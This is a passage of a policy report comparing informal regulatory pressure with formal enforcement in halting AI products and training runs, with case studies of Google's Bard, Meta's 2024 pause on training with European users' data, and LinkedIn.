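# Informal regulatory pressure and formal enforcement in stopping harmful AI deployments

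## The regulators, their tools and what counts as a halt

Regulators sometimes get a company to stop developing or offering an AI system without ordering it to. They write a letter, ask questions, call a meeting or voice their concerns in public, and the company gives way. In June 2024, for example, Meta put off training its AI models on the posts of Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, though no order, fine or court ruling compelled it to. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said in its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) that Meta had "responded to our request to pause and review" the plans.

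The reach of this method depends on how often companies stop when regulators ask, how long they stay stopped, and what orders, court applications and fines achieve by comparison. It also depends on whether the method could restrain the developers of the most capable AI models, since regulators have used it mostly on data protection and competition questions.

Informal pressure means a regulator's public statement, letter, meeting, request or inquiry that ends without a binding decision against the company. Formal enforcement means a binding order, an interim measure (a temporary binding order made before an investigation ends), a fine, a ruling against the company, or a promise that a court can enforce.

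### The regulators

Many of the European cases rest on data protection law, because AI models learn from text and images that often contain personal data. Ahmed Baladi, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn, argues in Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026) that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was its first effective enforcement framework for AI, well before the EU had an AI Act. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The ICO enforced that version until 30 September 2026, when a new body, the Information Commission, took over. According to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), the regulator's role and powers did not change. Most of the UK cases carry the older name. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers and enforces competition and consumer law.

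Under the GDPR, a company with its EU headquarters in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator. This lead authority supervises the company across the EU in cooperation with the other national regulators. Many US technology firms have their EU headquarters in Dublin, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025) describes itself as lead authority for many of the large global ones. A developer with no EU headquarters has no lead authority, so any national regulator can act against it directly. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has done this more readily than most. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Garante suspended access to ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika before fining their developers.

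The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces EU competition law, EU rules for large online platforms and, since August 2026, the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. Under the Act, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes its two main missions as protecting competition and protecting consumers. It has no general data protection law to enforce, and relies mostly on a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the fifty states, enforce their states' own similar consumer laws. They can act separately or sign a joint letter.

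### Tools that leave the choice with the company

A public statement is the mildest of these regulators' tools, and the company can ignore it without legal consequences. The ICO can also publish a formal warning that a planned use of data would probably break the law. A warning counts as informal pressure because it doesn't forbid the planned use, although the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lists warnings among the regulator's "corrective powers". If the company goes ahead and the ICO then finds a breach, the ignored warning makes enforcement more likely and can raise the fine, according to the ICO's consultation draft *Data protection enforcement procedural guidance* (2025). The company has no statutory right to appeal a warning and can only ask a court for permission to seek judicial review.

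The regulator raises its concerns directly with the company in a letter or meeting, often suggesting how to address them. Again, the company does not have to comply. Under the ICO's draft, the regulator may open an investigation if the company fails to address the concerns. A meeting can be enough on its own. *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, places Meta's postponement directly after a meeting with the DPC on 13 June.

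The next tool is the voluntary information request, which the ICO typically sends in writing before it decides whether to investigate. Companies have a general duty under data protection law to cooperate with the regulator, but ignoring a voluntary request carries no penalty of its own. The request has weight because the ICO can later ask the same questions in a form that the company must answer.

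In a compulsory inquiry, the company must by law answer the regulator's questions, but it does not have to stop anything. The ICO does this by sending an information notice, which does not require an open investigation. The company normally has at least 28 days to reply, though the ICO can cut this to 24 hours in urgent cases. If the company refuses, the ICO can inspect its premises under an assessment notice, summon individuals to interview, ask a court to order disclosure, or impose a fine. Knowingly giving a false answer on a material point is a crime. The company can appeal to a tribunal and, unless the notice is urgent, does not have to answer while the appeal is pending. The GDPR gives EU regulators comparable powers to demand information, carry out audits and obtain access to data, equipment and premises.

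The FTC's authority to ask questions is also wide. According to the FTC (2025), it may investigate the "organization, business, conduct, practices, and management" of companies whose business affects commerce. It mainly uses two instruments. An order under section 6(b) of the FTC Act requires a company to answer specific questions in writing, and the FTC can send such orders across an industry simply to study it. A civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, is used to investigate a possible breach of the law and can compel documents, written answers or testimony. The recipient may ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to order compliance. If a company ignores a 6(b) order, the FTC can also seek a penalty for each day of default.

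This report treats a subpoena as informal pressure because a company can answer every question in full and still keep its product on sale, so any decision to stop is the company's own.

When the ICO opens an investigation, it sends the company a letter setting out which legal duties it suspects the company of breaching. It usually announces the case on its website and states that it has reached no conclusion. The company must answer compulsory questions, as it had to before, but the investigation does not oblige it to suspend anything. The case remains informal pressure unless it ends in a binding decision (an order or a fine), which makes it formal enforcement.

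An undertaking is a company's promise to a regulator or a court. Its legal force depends on who receives it and under what law. The ICO may accept written assurances, signed by a senior representative, instead of opening a formal investigation. It expects to publish these assurances and monitors whether the company keeps them. A company that breaks them risks the investigation it had avoided, but breaking them is not itself an offence. Breaking a promise to a court, however, can be contempt. Competition law also gives some promises statutory force. The CMA can accept binding undertakings in merger cases, and the European Commission can turn a company's commitments into a binding decision.

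### Tools that bind

Regulators can use interim measures in urgent cases, but in Ireland the DPC needs a court order. Section 134 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, in the Law Reform Commission's revised text, lets it ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit a company's use of personal data where it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. If there is no time to hear the company first, the court can make an order on the DPC's evidence alone, for no more than seven working days. Under the GDPR's urgency procedure, a regulator that is not the lead authority can also impose provisional measures in its own country for up to three months. Companies risk contempt for defying a court order and a fine for defying a regulator's measure.

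The ICO has no exact equivalent, but it can issue a final order quickly. Its enforcement notices normally allow at least 28 days for compliance, but an urgent one can allow as little as 24 hours. Even then, the ICO must first conclude that the company has probably broken the law. Under the GDPR, a regulator can order a company to bring its practices into line by a set date, erase data, suspend transfers abroad, or stop using personal data, temporarily or permanently. For an AI developer, a ban on using personal data can amount to a ban on training a model or running a chatbot. The FTC obtains binding orders through its own proceedings or by settlement, and can ask a federal court for an injunction.

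A fine punishes a breach but does not necessarily stop the activity. Regulators can impose one alongside an order or instead of it, and an appeal can affect the two differently. The DPC fined TikTok €530 million over data transfers to China and ordered it to suspend them. Irish Legal News' *High Court* reported that TikTok's appeal automatically froze the fine but not the order. TikTok had to ask a judge separately to put the order on hold, and the judge agreed.

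The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has two tiers of fine. The lower tier covers breaches of duties such as security and record-keeping, while the upper covers breaches of the basic principles of lawful data use, violations of people's rights over their data, and failure to obey a regulator's order. In each tier the maximum fine is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The share is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion faces a maximum upper-tier fine of €4 billion.

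The FTC is in a weaker position. It normally cannot obtain a civil penalty for an unfair or deceptive practice as such, but it can if the company has broken an FTC rule or an earlier consent order, according to *What can you buy for $51,744* by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The maximum is then $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations. One practice can involve many violations.

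| Regulator | Law | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover (lower tier: £8.7 million or 2%) |
| DPC, Garante | *General Data Protection Regulation* | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover (lower tier: €10 million or 2%) |
| CMA | UK competition and consumer law | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| European Commission | EU competition law | 10% of worldwide turnover |
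| European Commission | Digital Markets Act | 10% of worldwide turnover, 20% for repeated breaches |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| European Commission | AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| FTC | FTC Act | $53,088 per violation of a rule or final order |
| State attorneys general | State consumer laws | Varies; $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law |

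### Halt, pause and modification

A halt occurs when a company stops, suspends or withholds an AI system, a feature or a training run, either everywhere or in one territory. If the company later resumes in the same or a changed form, the halt was a pause. Meta's 2024 decision became a pause in the UK that September, when the ICO (2024) announced that the company would go ahead after making it simpler for users to object. A modification is a change to terms, safeguards or features while the system goes ahead. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten developers changed their data practices at the ICO's prompting. Those changes were modifications. They may have protected more people than some halts did, but they are not evidence that a regulator can get a system stopped by asking.

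Halts also differ in what the company stops doing. A company that gives up a training run, or one source of training data, can keep selling its existing models. Withdrawing a live product takes away something customers already use and perhaps pay for, which holding back a launch does not. A regulator's success in stopping the use of training data is therefore weak evidence that a letter could get a popular chatbot switched off.

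Some cases are hard to classify. In August 2024, during an urgent application by the DPC to the Irish High Court, the social media company X agreed to suspend its use of certain European users' posts to train its chatbot Grok. The DPC (2024) welcomed the agreement, and the case ended without a ruling that X had broken the law. This counts as formal enforcement, though X stopped by agreement, because X agreed only when a judge might have ordered it to stop. The DPC told the court that X had already refused its requests, according to Echo Live's *Irish watchdog takes Elon Musk's X to court*. The court also backed X's promise, and the DPC dropped the case only once X had agreed to keep to it permanently, as the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X* (2024) records. The case counts as a halt in the use of training data, since Grok itself remained available.

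A company may also withhold a product before anyone asks it to. That is a halt, but it counts as a result of informal pressure only if a regulator had already approached the company about the activity in question. If general fear of European law were enough, almost any delayed launch could qualify. Meta's assistant, Meta AI, is a borderline case. When Meta postponed its AI training in 2024, it said it could not launch the assistant in Europe for the time being because, without local data, it could offer only "a second-rate experience", as quoted in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Meta pauses plans to train AI with user data*. The regulators' published statements concerned the training. Meta itself decided to hold back the assistant because of its quality, though that decision followed from the regulators' request. The postponed training and the delayed launch are best counted as one halt with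 a knock-on effect. This method misses products that companies quietly shelve because they expect a regulator to object, so any tally of halts will understate regulators' influence by an amount that nobody outside the companies can measure.

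## Why a company stops when it is only asked

A company may be free to refuse a regulator's request, but its decision depends on what it expects the regulator to do next and how much a delay would cost.

### From first alert to closure

The exchange starts when the regulator learns of a plan or a product, whether from a company announcement, a user complaint, a news story or an employee. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, an influential book on how regulators deal with business, report that inspectors of US and Australian nursing homes got a useful tip from staff on nearly every visit. Inspectors who were friendly and used persuasion heard more than those who behaved like police.

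The regulator may then ask the company to wait while it reviews a plan, to drop one source of data, to change a feature or just to explain itself. It does not need proof of wrongdoing. In January 2010 the FTC wrote to 78 retailers that sold clothing labelled as bamboo. According to Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, nothing in the letter suggested that the FTC had evidence against the retailers. Its staff were merely "concerned" that the cloth might be rayon. But the FTC had taken action against four bamboo clothing manufacturers in August 2009, so a retailer could guess what might follow if it ignored the letter.

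When a regulator informally asks a company to stop, the company learns which law the regulator has in mind and how seriously it takes the matter. The company usually knows the facts better than the regulator does, but it knows less about how far the regulator is willing to go.

The company can stop, refuse, offer changes, or carry on while it negotiates. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which a firm often does best by negotiating, even if compliance would be cheap, because negotiating postpones the expense and may win concessions. This tactic fails only if the regulator raises the penalty for holding out.

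Regulators resolve some cases quickly. In 2005 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sent a letter of inquiry to Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. Brito recounts that within a month the company had signed a consent decree, a binding settlement, and paid $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The case began with a letter, but the decree makes it formal enforcement.

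Other companies stop first and challenge the regulator afterwards. In *Relco, Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1975), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas described a manufacturer that agreed to suspend production of a device after the commission listed features it considered unsafe. The commission had presented no formal report of defects, and the manufacturer later sued. A halt can also be short. TechFreedom (2025), a US think tank, protested in an open letter that Disney had suspended Jimmy Kimmel's talk show under pressure from the FCC. Disney brought the show back six days after suspending it.

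### A rule for the company's choice

A simple rule captures the main calculation. The company stops if

D < pL + R

where D is the cost of the delay, p is the chance that refusing leads to a binding order, L is the loss from that order and R is the cost of refusal to the company's reputation.

Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator asks a company to hold back an AI feature for 12 weeks and that each week costs the company €2 million. D, the cost of the delay, is then €24 million. If the company sees a 20% chance of an order that would cost it €150 million, and expects €5 million of damage to its reputation, refusing costs 0.2 × 150 + 5 = €35 million on average. That is more than the delay costs, so the company stops. It would refuse if it put the chance of an order below about 13%, since (24 − 5) ÷ 150 is roughly 0.13.

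Now suppose that each week of delay costs €50 million, so a 12-week delay costs €600 million. Even if the order were certain, refusing would cost the company €155 million, which is less than the cost of stopping.

That result depends on L staying at €150 million, which is reasonable if the order is a fine or a duty to delete some data. An order that took the same feature off the market for the same 12 weeks would cost the company another €600 million, raising L to €750 million. The company would then do better to stop, but only if it put the chance of an order above 79%. For a very valuable product, a request works only if the company is nearly sure that the regulator can and will halt the product itself.

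| Weekly cost of delay | Chance of an order | Loss from the order | Cost of stopping | Cost of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2m | 20% | €150m | €24m | €35m | Stop |
| €2m | 10% | €150m | €24m | €20m | Refuse |
| €50m | 100% | €150m | €600m | €155m | Refuse |
| €50m | 50% | €750m | €600m | €380m | Refuse |
| €50m | 100% | €750m | €600m | €755m | Stop |

The rule also assumes that stopping removes the risk of an order, which is not always true. Brito describes the case of Buckyballs, small magnets that a New York company sold as a desk toy. After reports that children had swallowed such magnets, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission contacted the company in 2010 about its age labels. The company changed the labels, added warnings and cooperated in a voluntary recall, yet in Brito's account the commission's threats eventually drove it out of business. If a company expects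 further action even after it complies, p should measure only how much stopping reduces the risk. Similarly, R should include only the publicity that refusal adds, since some of the damage is already done if the regulator has criticised the company in public.

### What the rule leaves out

A large AI company will deal with the same regulator again over its next model or feature. Ayres and Braithwaite advise regulators to play "tit-for-tat", cooperating until the company cheats, punishing it when it does, and forgiving it once it cooperates again. A company facing such a regulator may accept a delay it would otherwise refuse, because refusing would make later dealings harder. But yielding is also risky, because a regulator that has obtained one postponement easily may well ask for another.

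The company doesn't really know p either. A regulator usually has several possible sanctions, each with its own likelihood, so pL is really the sum p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that even a large firm with excellent lawyers would find these probabilities expensive to estimate, which gives the regulator room to bluff. They cite Keith Hawkins's 1984 study of British water pollution inspectors. Courts imposed trivial fines on polluters, so the inspectors stressed the humiliation of appearing in court and made prosecution seem inevitable. The bluff could always fail against a company that was ready to litigate.

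People inside a company also want different things. In his fieldwork, Braithwaite saw safety directors at coal mines take inspectors aside and point them to hazards that head office would not pay to fix. Safety and legal departments sometimes exaggerate a regulator's power because doing so gives them more influence within the company. Investors may also push a company to comply. Cortez, in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era*, found that share prices can fall steeply when an agency announces an investigation, even a preliminary one that has uncovered nothing.

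Some managers comply even when the rule predicts they will refuse. Braithwaite found that nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. Managers told him they agreed because it was the law or because they thought the inspector was right. His interviews and observations cannot show how common such motives are. Unlike most AI developers, nursing home managers also see, every day, the people they might harm.

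### The enforcement pyramid

If a company's answer depends on what it expects after a refusal, a regulator can make its requests more persuasive by making the next steps credible. This is the idea behind Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* describes as arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement. In their example, the regulator starts with informal pressure, first persuasion and then a warning letter. If the company still refuses, the regulator moves on to civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally its permanent loss. The model is a pyramid because regulators should use the lower steps most.

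A regulator that has only a drastic sanction has little leverage, because L is huge but p is close to zero. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible except for extraordinary offences. Daniels (2012), in *When Agencies Go Nuclear*, calls such powers "regulatory nukes" and also finds them politically unavailable in all but extreme cases. Intermediate sanctions raise p because a regulator can actually use them.

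Ayres and Braithwaite also expect that the more severe the top sanction, the more cases regulators will settle at the bottom. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies by Braithwaite and colleagues partly fits this. One group of agencies, which Ayres and Braithwaite called "benign big guns", had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, but almost never used them or prosecuted anyone. But Braithwaite and colleagues could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, and agencies that had grown too close to their industries might have behaved the same way.

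The main objection is that a company can exploit a regulator that always starts by asking nicely. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that a profit-seeking firm will do this if it expects never to deal with the regulator again. They reply that punishing every firm from the outset would cost more than governments can afford and would alienate firms that were willing to comply. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) quotes Braithwaite arguing more broadly that punishment and persuasion each work in some cases and backfire in others. The *responsive regulation* page on Braithwaite's website lists later studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence.

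Large AI companies deal with regulators repeatedly, so the objection about one-off dealings applies less to them. Timing is a harder problem, because a regulator may need months to work through the steps, and by then a company may have finished a training run or built up a large user base.

### Agency threats

The pyramid assumes that the regulator has rules to enforce, but new technology often arrives before anyone has written them. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defends threats as a way to deal with this gap. A threat in his sense may be a warning letter, a speech or a private meeting, as long as it warns of what the agency might do about particular conduct. His reasoning, which Brito quotes at length, is that a formal rule based on poor information may last for years, while doing nothing lets an industry settle its habits without any public say. A threat is fast, and the agency can withdraw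 it if it proves mistaken. Wu would use threats mainly in rapidly changing industries, and finds them much harder to justify in settled ones.

Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, uses a broader definition that covers any statement or action by officials with regulatory power that conveys how they want a company to behave, even if they don't state the consequences. He expects this pressure to have more effect when officials also take a concrete step towards regulation, such as holding a hearing or sending a formal request for information. In the decision rule, such a step would raise the company's estimate of p.

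Brito mainly objects that Wu offers a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or begin making a rule and abandon it later. He also argues that mistaken threats do real damage if they change what companies do, and that the risk of a mistake is greatest in the fast-moving industries where Wu would use them. Wu accepts that officials can abuse threats, and lists uses that he would presume abusive, such as getting around limits set by Congress. Brito answers that one of Wu's examples, the Madison River inquiry, fails this test. The inquiry followed a speech in which the FCC's chairman told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", but courts later found that the FCC lacked the authority to impose such rules.

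Madison River's decision to give in is still understandable, because paying $15,000 and promising to stop blocking calls probably cost it less than a legal fight would have. The case shows that a regulator with doubtful powers can win a small concession from a small company, but it offers little evidence of how a large company with a valuable product at stake would respond.

Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, raises a different objection, that a flexible first response can become a weak permanent one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on informal threats when software began to appear in medical devices, and its approach became outdated as computing changed. The FCC also began with threats to internet providers, but soon followed them with binding rules and enforcement. Cortez concludes that agencies should use threats only briefly, before taking legally binding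 action. This also partly answers Brito, since it gives companies firm rules earlier, along with something to challenge in court.

### Adverse publicity

Publicity can hurt a company before the regulator has proved anything. Gellhorn (1973), in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies*, based his account partly on interviews with agency staff and with the companies and people they had named. Agencies mostly used publicity to inform or warn, he found, but sometimes to punish a company or push it into a settlement. The size of R, in his analysis, depends on four things:

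- how strongly the public disapproves of the conduct
- how much the company needs a good reputation
- how far the damage spreads beyond the conduct in question
- how likely the news is to reach the public

By these measures, a consumer technology company with many products has more to fear from bad publicity than a little-known developer that sells to other businesses. Companies also fear publicity for reasons besides money. Executives whose companies had been through scandals told Braithwaite and his colleague Brent Fisse that they cared deeply about their reputations, though few of the companies had suffered serious financial damage.

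Agency publicity can ruin a company, even when it is meant to protect the public. Gellhorn cites the FDA's announcement that it had found botulin, a deadly toxin, in cans of Bon Vivant soup. His main objection was that agencies could inflict such harm without published standards or safeguards. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, agreed in part in *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973). It acknowledged the risk of unfair injury but replied that publicity is often necessary to warn of a danger when no equally effective alternative exists.

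When Cortez returned to the question almost four decades later, the FDA and FTC had adopted standards, but most agencies had not, and courts were still reluctant to review agency announcements. A company that objects can do little more than publish its own explanation, which may annoy the regulator further. Cortez proposed that courts review publicity used as punishment and that Congress, if necessary, strengthen agencies' formal powers so that they rely less on such publicity.

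### Evidence from other industries

Álvarez Ugarte surveys many studies in which official pressure changed what companies did. Swedish textile firms, for instance, committed to using less of certain chemicals. He also reports that companies were more likely to enter voluntary environmental agreements where the authorities had shown that they would enforce the law, much as the pyramid predicts. But many of these studies concern threats of new regulation, and the companies typically changed prices or made voluntary commitments, which is a smaller sacrifice than withdrawing a product. The studies probably also overstate how often pressure works, because researchers may never learn of private threats that companies ignored.

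The effect of warning letters is hard to isolate because agencies often add other pressure. FDA warning letters allege a breach and set a deadline for correcting it. Brito notes that the FDA has sometimes also advised government purchasers not to deal with the recipient until it resolves the matter. Since the federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs, a manufacturer may have little choice but to comply. If it sued, the FDA would argue that the dispute was not yet ready for a judge. Companies that comply with such letters are responding to an immediate loss of sales as well as the prospect of an order.

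The strongest quantitative evidence concerns publicity. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied the press releases that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing in 2009 about serious workplace violations. A fine of at least $40,000 triggered a release, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. Employers with fines just above and just below such a cutoff should be similar in other respects, so Johnson could isolate the effect of the publicity. He found that a release led other workplaces to comply substantially better and that their workers suffered fewer injuries. Talking Biz News gives the improvement in compliance as 73%. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same result without publicity.

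OSHA had already inspected and fined the employers it named, so Johnson measured how far publicity extends the reach of formal enforcement, not whether publicity can replace it. The employers who improved had read about someone else's punishment and had not received a request themselves. His evidence suggests that they feared costly reactions from their own workers, and the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect. An AI company's R would similarly depend on whether its staff, customers or business partners were likely to act on the news.

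## Requests to stop training AI on personal data

Between 2023 and 2026, Google held back an AI product, and Meta, LinkedIn and X each held back a source of training data, after the Irish or UK data protection regulator raised concerns. No order required them to do so.

The Irish cases grew out of routine work that the DPC calls supervision. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes supervision as a voluntary arrangement, separate from formal inquiries, that lets DPC staff influence a product before the company starts using people's data. The DPC's supervision of AI increased considerably between 2021 and 2025, partly because of generative AI.

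### Google's Bard

Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to users in the US and UK in March 2023. In May it extended Bard to about 180 countries, none of them in the EU. It then told the DPC that it planned to launch Bard in the EU in mid-June. On 13 June the DPC told journalists that it had not yet had a detailed briefing or seen a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of a planned use of personal data and how the company will reduce them. Google put off the launch and opened Bard in the EU on 13 July, with clearer information for users and more control over their data. It also agreed to report back to the DPC after three months.

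The DPC's intervention probably explains the June delay, but not the whole wait. Google had already left the EU out in May, before the DPC said anything in public. The Garante had also suspended ChatGPT that spring, which showed Google that a European regulator would act against a chatbot.

The delay did not affect the data inside the model. A year later, Fratta (2024) wrote in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. Fratta was a privacy policy director at Meta and was defending the company's plan to do the same.

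### Meta's pause in June 2024

In March 2024, Meta told the DPC that it wanted to train its large language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts and comments by adults in the EU and the slightly larger European Economic Area (EEA). heise's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being* puts monthly EU users at about 261 million for Facebook and 264 million for Instagram.

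Meta relied on "legitimate interests" instead of asking for consent. This legal ground in the GDPR allows a company to use personal data it needs for a legitimate purpose, unless people's own interests and rights outweigh that purpose. Users could object by filling in a form. Starting on 22 May, Meta sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails about the plan, according to Fratta. The new policy was due to take effect on 26 June.

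The campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems, argued that Meta needed consent. It filed complaints with 11 national authorities, according to *Meta suspends using users' data to train artificial intelligence* by UODO, Poland's regulator. The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024) lists the countries involved as ten EU members and Norway. The objection form also drew criticism because users had to give reasons for objecting.

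Some regulators shared the concern. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information received several complaints, contacted the DPC and advised users with doubts to object before 26 June. The Commissioner also pointed out in a press release that the DPC could suspend or prohibit the training throughout the EU and EEA until Meta had fully demonstrated that it complied with the GDPR. Before it decided anything, Meta therefore knew what a binding order might look like and that other authorities were discussing one.

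On 10 June Fratta was still defending the plan, writing that some activists were advocating "extreme approaches to data and AI" that did not reflect European law. Meta met the DPC on 13 June, and the next day Meta announced that it would delay the training. It said it was disappointed by the request the DPC had made on behalf of the other European authorities, and that it remained "highly confident" that its approach was lawful.

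These four days are good evidence that the regulators' request was the immediate cause. Meta had answered angry users and activists with arguments for weeks, but it stopped within a day of meeting the regulator that could have banned the training.

The complaints still mattered, because they probably changed what the DPC asked for. According to heise, the DPC was at first inclined to let the plan go ahead but reconsidered after the protests, without explaining why. The DPC says instead that it found problems when it reviewed Meta's first correspondence and raised them with the company, which then paused. Meta's irritation fits heise's account better. Fratta complained that the European authorities had known about the plan since March and that Meta had already incorporated their feedback, which suggests that nobody had asked it to stop until June. Fortune (2025) later attributed the pause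 simply to activists' privacy concerns, omitting the DPC's role in acting on them.

The ICO's role in the pause is harder to establish. The ICO said it had passed on UK users' concerns and asked Meta to pause and review its plans. The ICO (2024) repeated in a letter to Open Rights Group, a UK digital rights organisation, that Meta had paused in response to its request. But in its announcement, Meta named only the DPC as having asked for a delay, and said the delay would also give it time to deal with "specific requests" from the ICO before training started. Meta's account can be read to mean that the UK pause was partly a result of the Irish one.

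Nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether the ICO explicitly asked Meta for a halt, or how long a halt it had in mind. Their correspondence might settle this, but the ICO has not released it. In July 2024 the ICO (2024) refused a request for its letters to Meta, explaining that Meta had contacted it first and that the law barred it from disclosing what the company had told it in confidence. That October it refused a wider request that included meeting minutes.

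According to Silicon Republic, Schrems immediately pointed out that Meta had not changed its privacy policy, the step that "would make this commitment legally binding". Meta did change the policy on 26 June, according to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, and announced that it would inform users before it began using their data. It gave no date for the start of training. The DPC could cite a public announcement if Meta broke its commitment, but it had no formal undertaking.

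### Two resumptions

In the UK, Meta announced on 13 September 2024, 91 days after the pause, that it would go ahead with the training. It had made the objection form simpler and easier to find and given people longer to use it. Notifications would start the following week and training "over the coming months", according to Meta's *Building AI Technology for the UK in a Responsible and Transparent Way* (2024).

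Meta kept its main position, still relying on legitimate interests instead of asking for consent. It welcomed the ICO's guidance as supporting its use of that legal ground, but the ICO said that it had given no regulatory approval and that Meta remained responsible for showing that it complied with the law. Open Rights Group's *ICO fails UK Meta users* objected that people's data would go into Meta's AI products unless they opted out, and that a simpler opt-out form did not fix this.

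The EU pause lasted much longer. In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree on common positions, for a formal opinion on AI models and personal data. The DPC's *Data Protection Commission welcomes conclusion of proceedings relating to X's AI tool* explains that the DPC wanted agreement on basic issues, such as when developing and running a model involves personal data. The EDPB published its opinion in December. Meta then revised its proposal, and the DPC collected comments from the other authorities and made further recommendations. On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would resume training, which it scheduled for 27 May.

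| | UK | EU and EEA |
|---|---|---|
| Meta announces the pause | 14 June 2024 | 14 June 2024 |
| Meta announces that it will resume | 13 September 2024 | 14 April 2025 |
| Days between the two announcements | 91 | 304 |
| Planned start of training | "over the coming months" | 27 May 2025 |
| Days from pause to planned start | More than 91 | 347 |

Meta stopped the same activity in the UK and the EU on the same day, and the UK's data protection law is largely a copy of the EU's, yet the EU pause was more than three times as long. The main difference was that the ICO could decide on its own, while the DPC had complaints in 11 countries to consider and chose to seek an opinion setting out a common European position first. The opinion took about three months, and Meta's announcement came four months later. The comparison is less useful for judging how often companies comply, because Meta made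 one decision for both territories.

The extra time bought some extra protection. The DPC credits Meta with:

- updated notices and a longer notice period
- an objection form that was easier to use and worked inside the apps in every country
- measures to remove identifying details, filter the training data and filter what the model produces
- revised risk assessments

The list slightly overstates the effect of the pause, though. It includes the notifications that Meta sent in 2024, most of which went out before the pause. It also counts users' access to the objection form for over a year, but the form had been open since May 2024, and the pause only gave people longer to use it.

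The plan had grown in one respect. Fratta wrote in 2024 that Meta expected to use people's interactions with its AI features at some point "in the future", but Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) listed queries to Meta AI as training material from the outset. Consent was still not required, so noyb had won a long delay and a better form but had lost its central argument with the DPC.

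Meta said the EDPB's opinion "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations", according to ITPro's *Meta just revived plans to train AI models with European user data*. The DPC, however, describes the opinion as giving only general criteria for authorities to apply, and says Meta reassessed its plan after reading them. A company that pauses can evidently become more confident in its legal position even if the regulator has approved nothing.

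Meta launched Meta AI, the assistant it had held back for lack of local data, in Europe in March 2025, a month before it announced the new training and two months before the training was due to start. A launch was therefore possible without the data. Meta may have improved the assistant in other ways or decided that waiting had become too expensive. Either way, the regulators' request affected the product only for as long as Meta thought the delay worthwhile.

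The DPC stayed involved after training resumed. It required Meta to submit a report in October 2025 on whether the new safeguards worked and were appropriate. By then, Meta would have been training for about four months. A regulator that finds a problem at that stage can still demand changes to later training, but the first round is already over.

### LinkedIn

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional networking site, had its first recorded contact with the ICO on this subject in the same weeks as Meta. It met the ICO in June 2024 to explain its approach to generative AI. On 18 June an ICO policy officer followed up by email to ask for the data protection impact assessments for two generative AI features, one for Premium subscribers and one for business customers (Steele, 2024, *ICO/LinkedIn follow up*). She also asked what users saw when they used the features. She set a deadline of 28 June but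 invited LinkedIn to say if that caused any difficulty, and she offered to pass its views to colleagues consulting on AI policy.

The ICO (2024) released the email with parts blacked out, saying that disclosure could harm its regulatory work. The published text contains no request for LinkedIn to stop anything and no mention of training models on members' data.

Three months later, on 18 September, the news site 404 Media revealed that LinkedIn was using members' content to train AI and had started before updating its terms of service and privacy policy. The Record's *UK regulator stops LinkedIn from training AI models with British users' content* reports that LinkedIn's general counsel announced the updated policy only after the story ran. On 20 September the ICO announced that LinkedIn had suspended training on UK users' data "pending further engagement".

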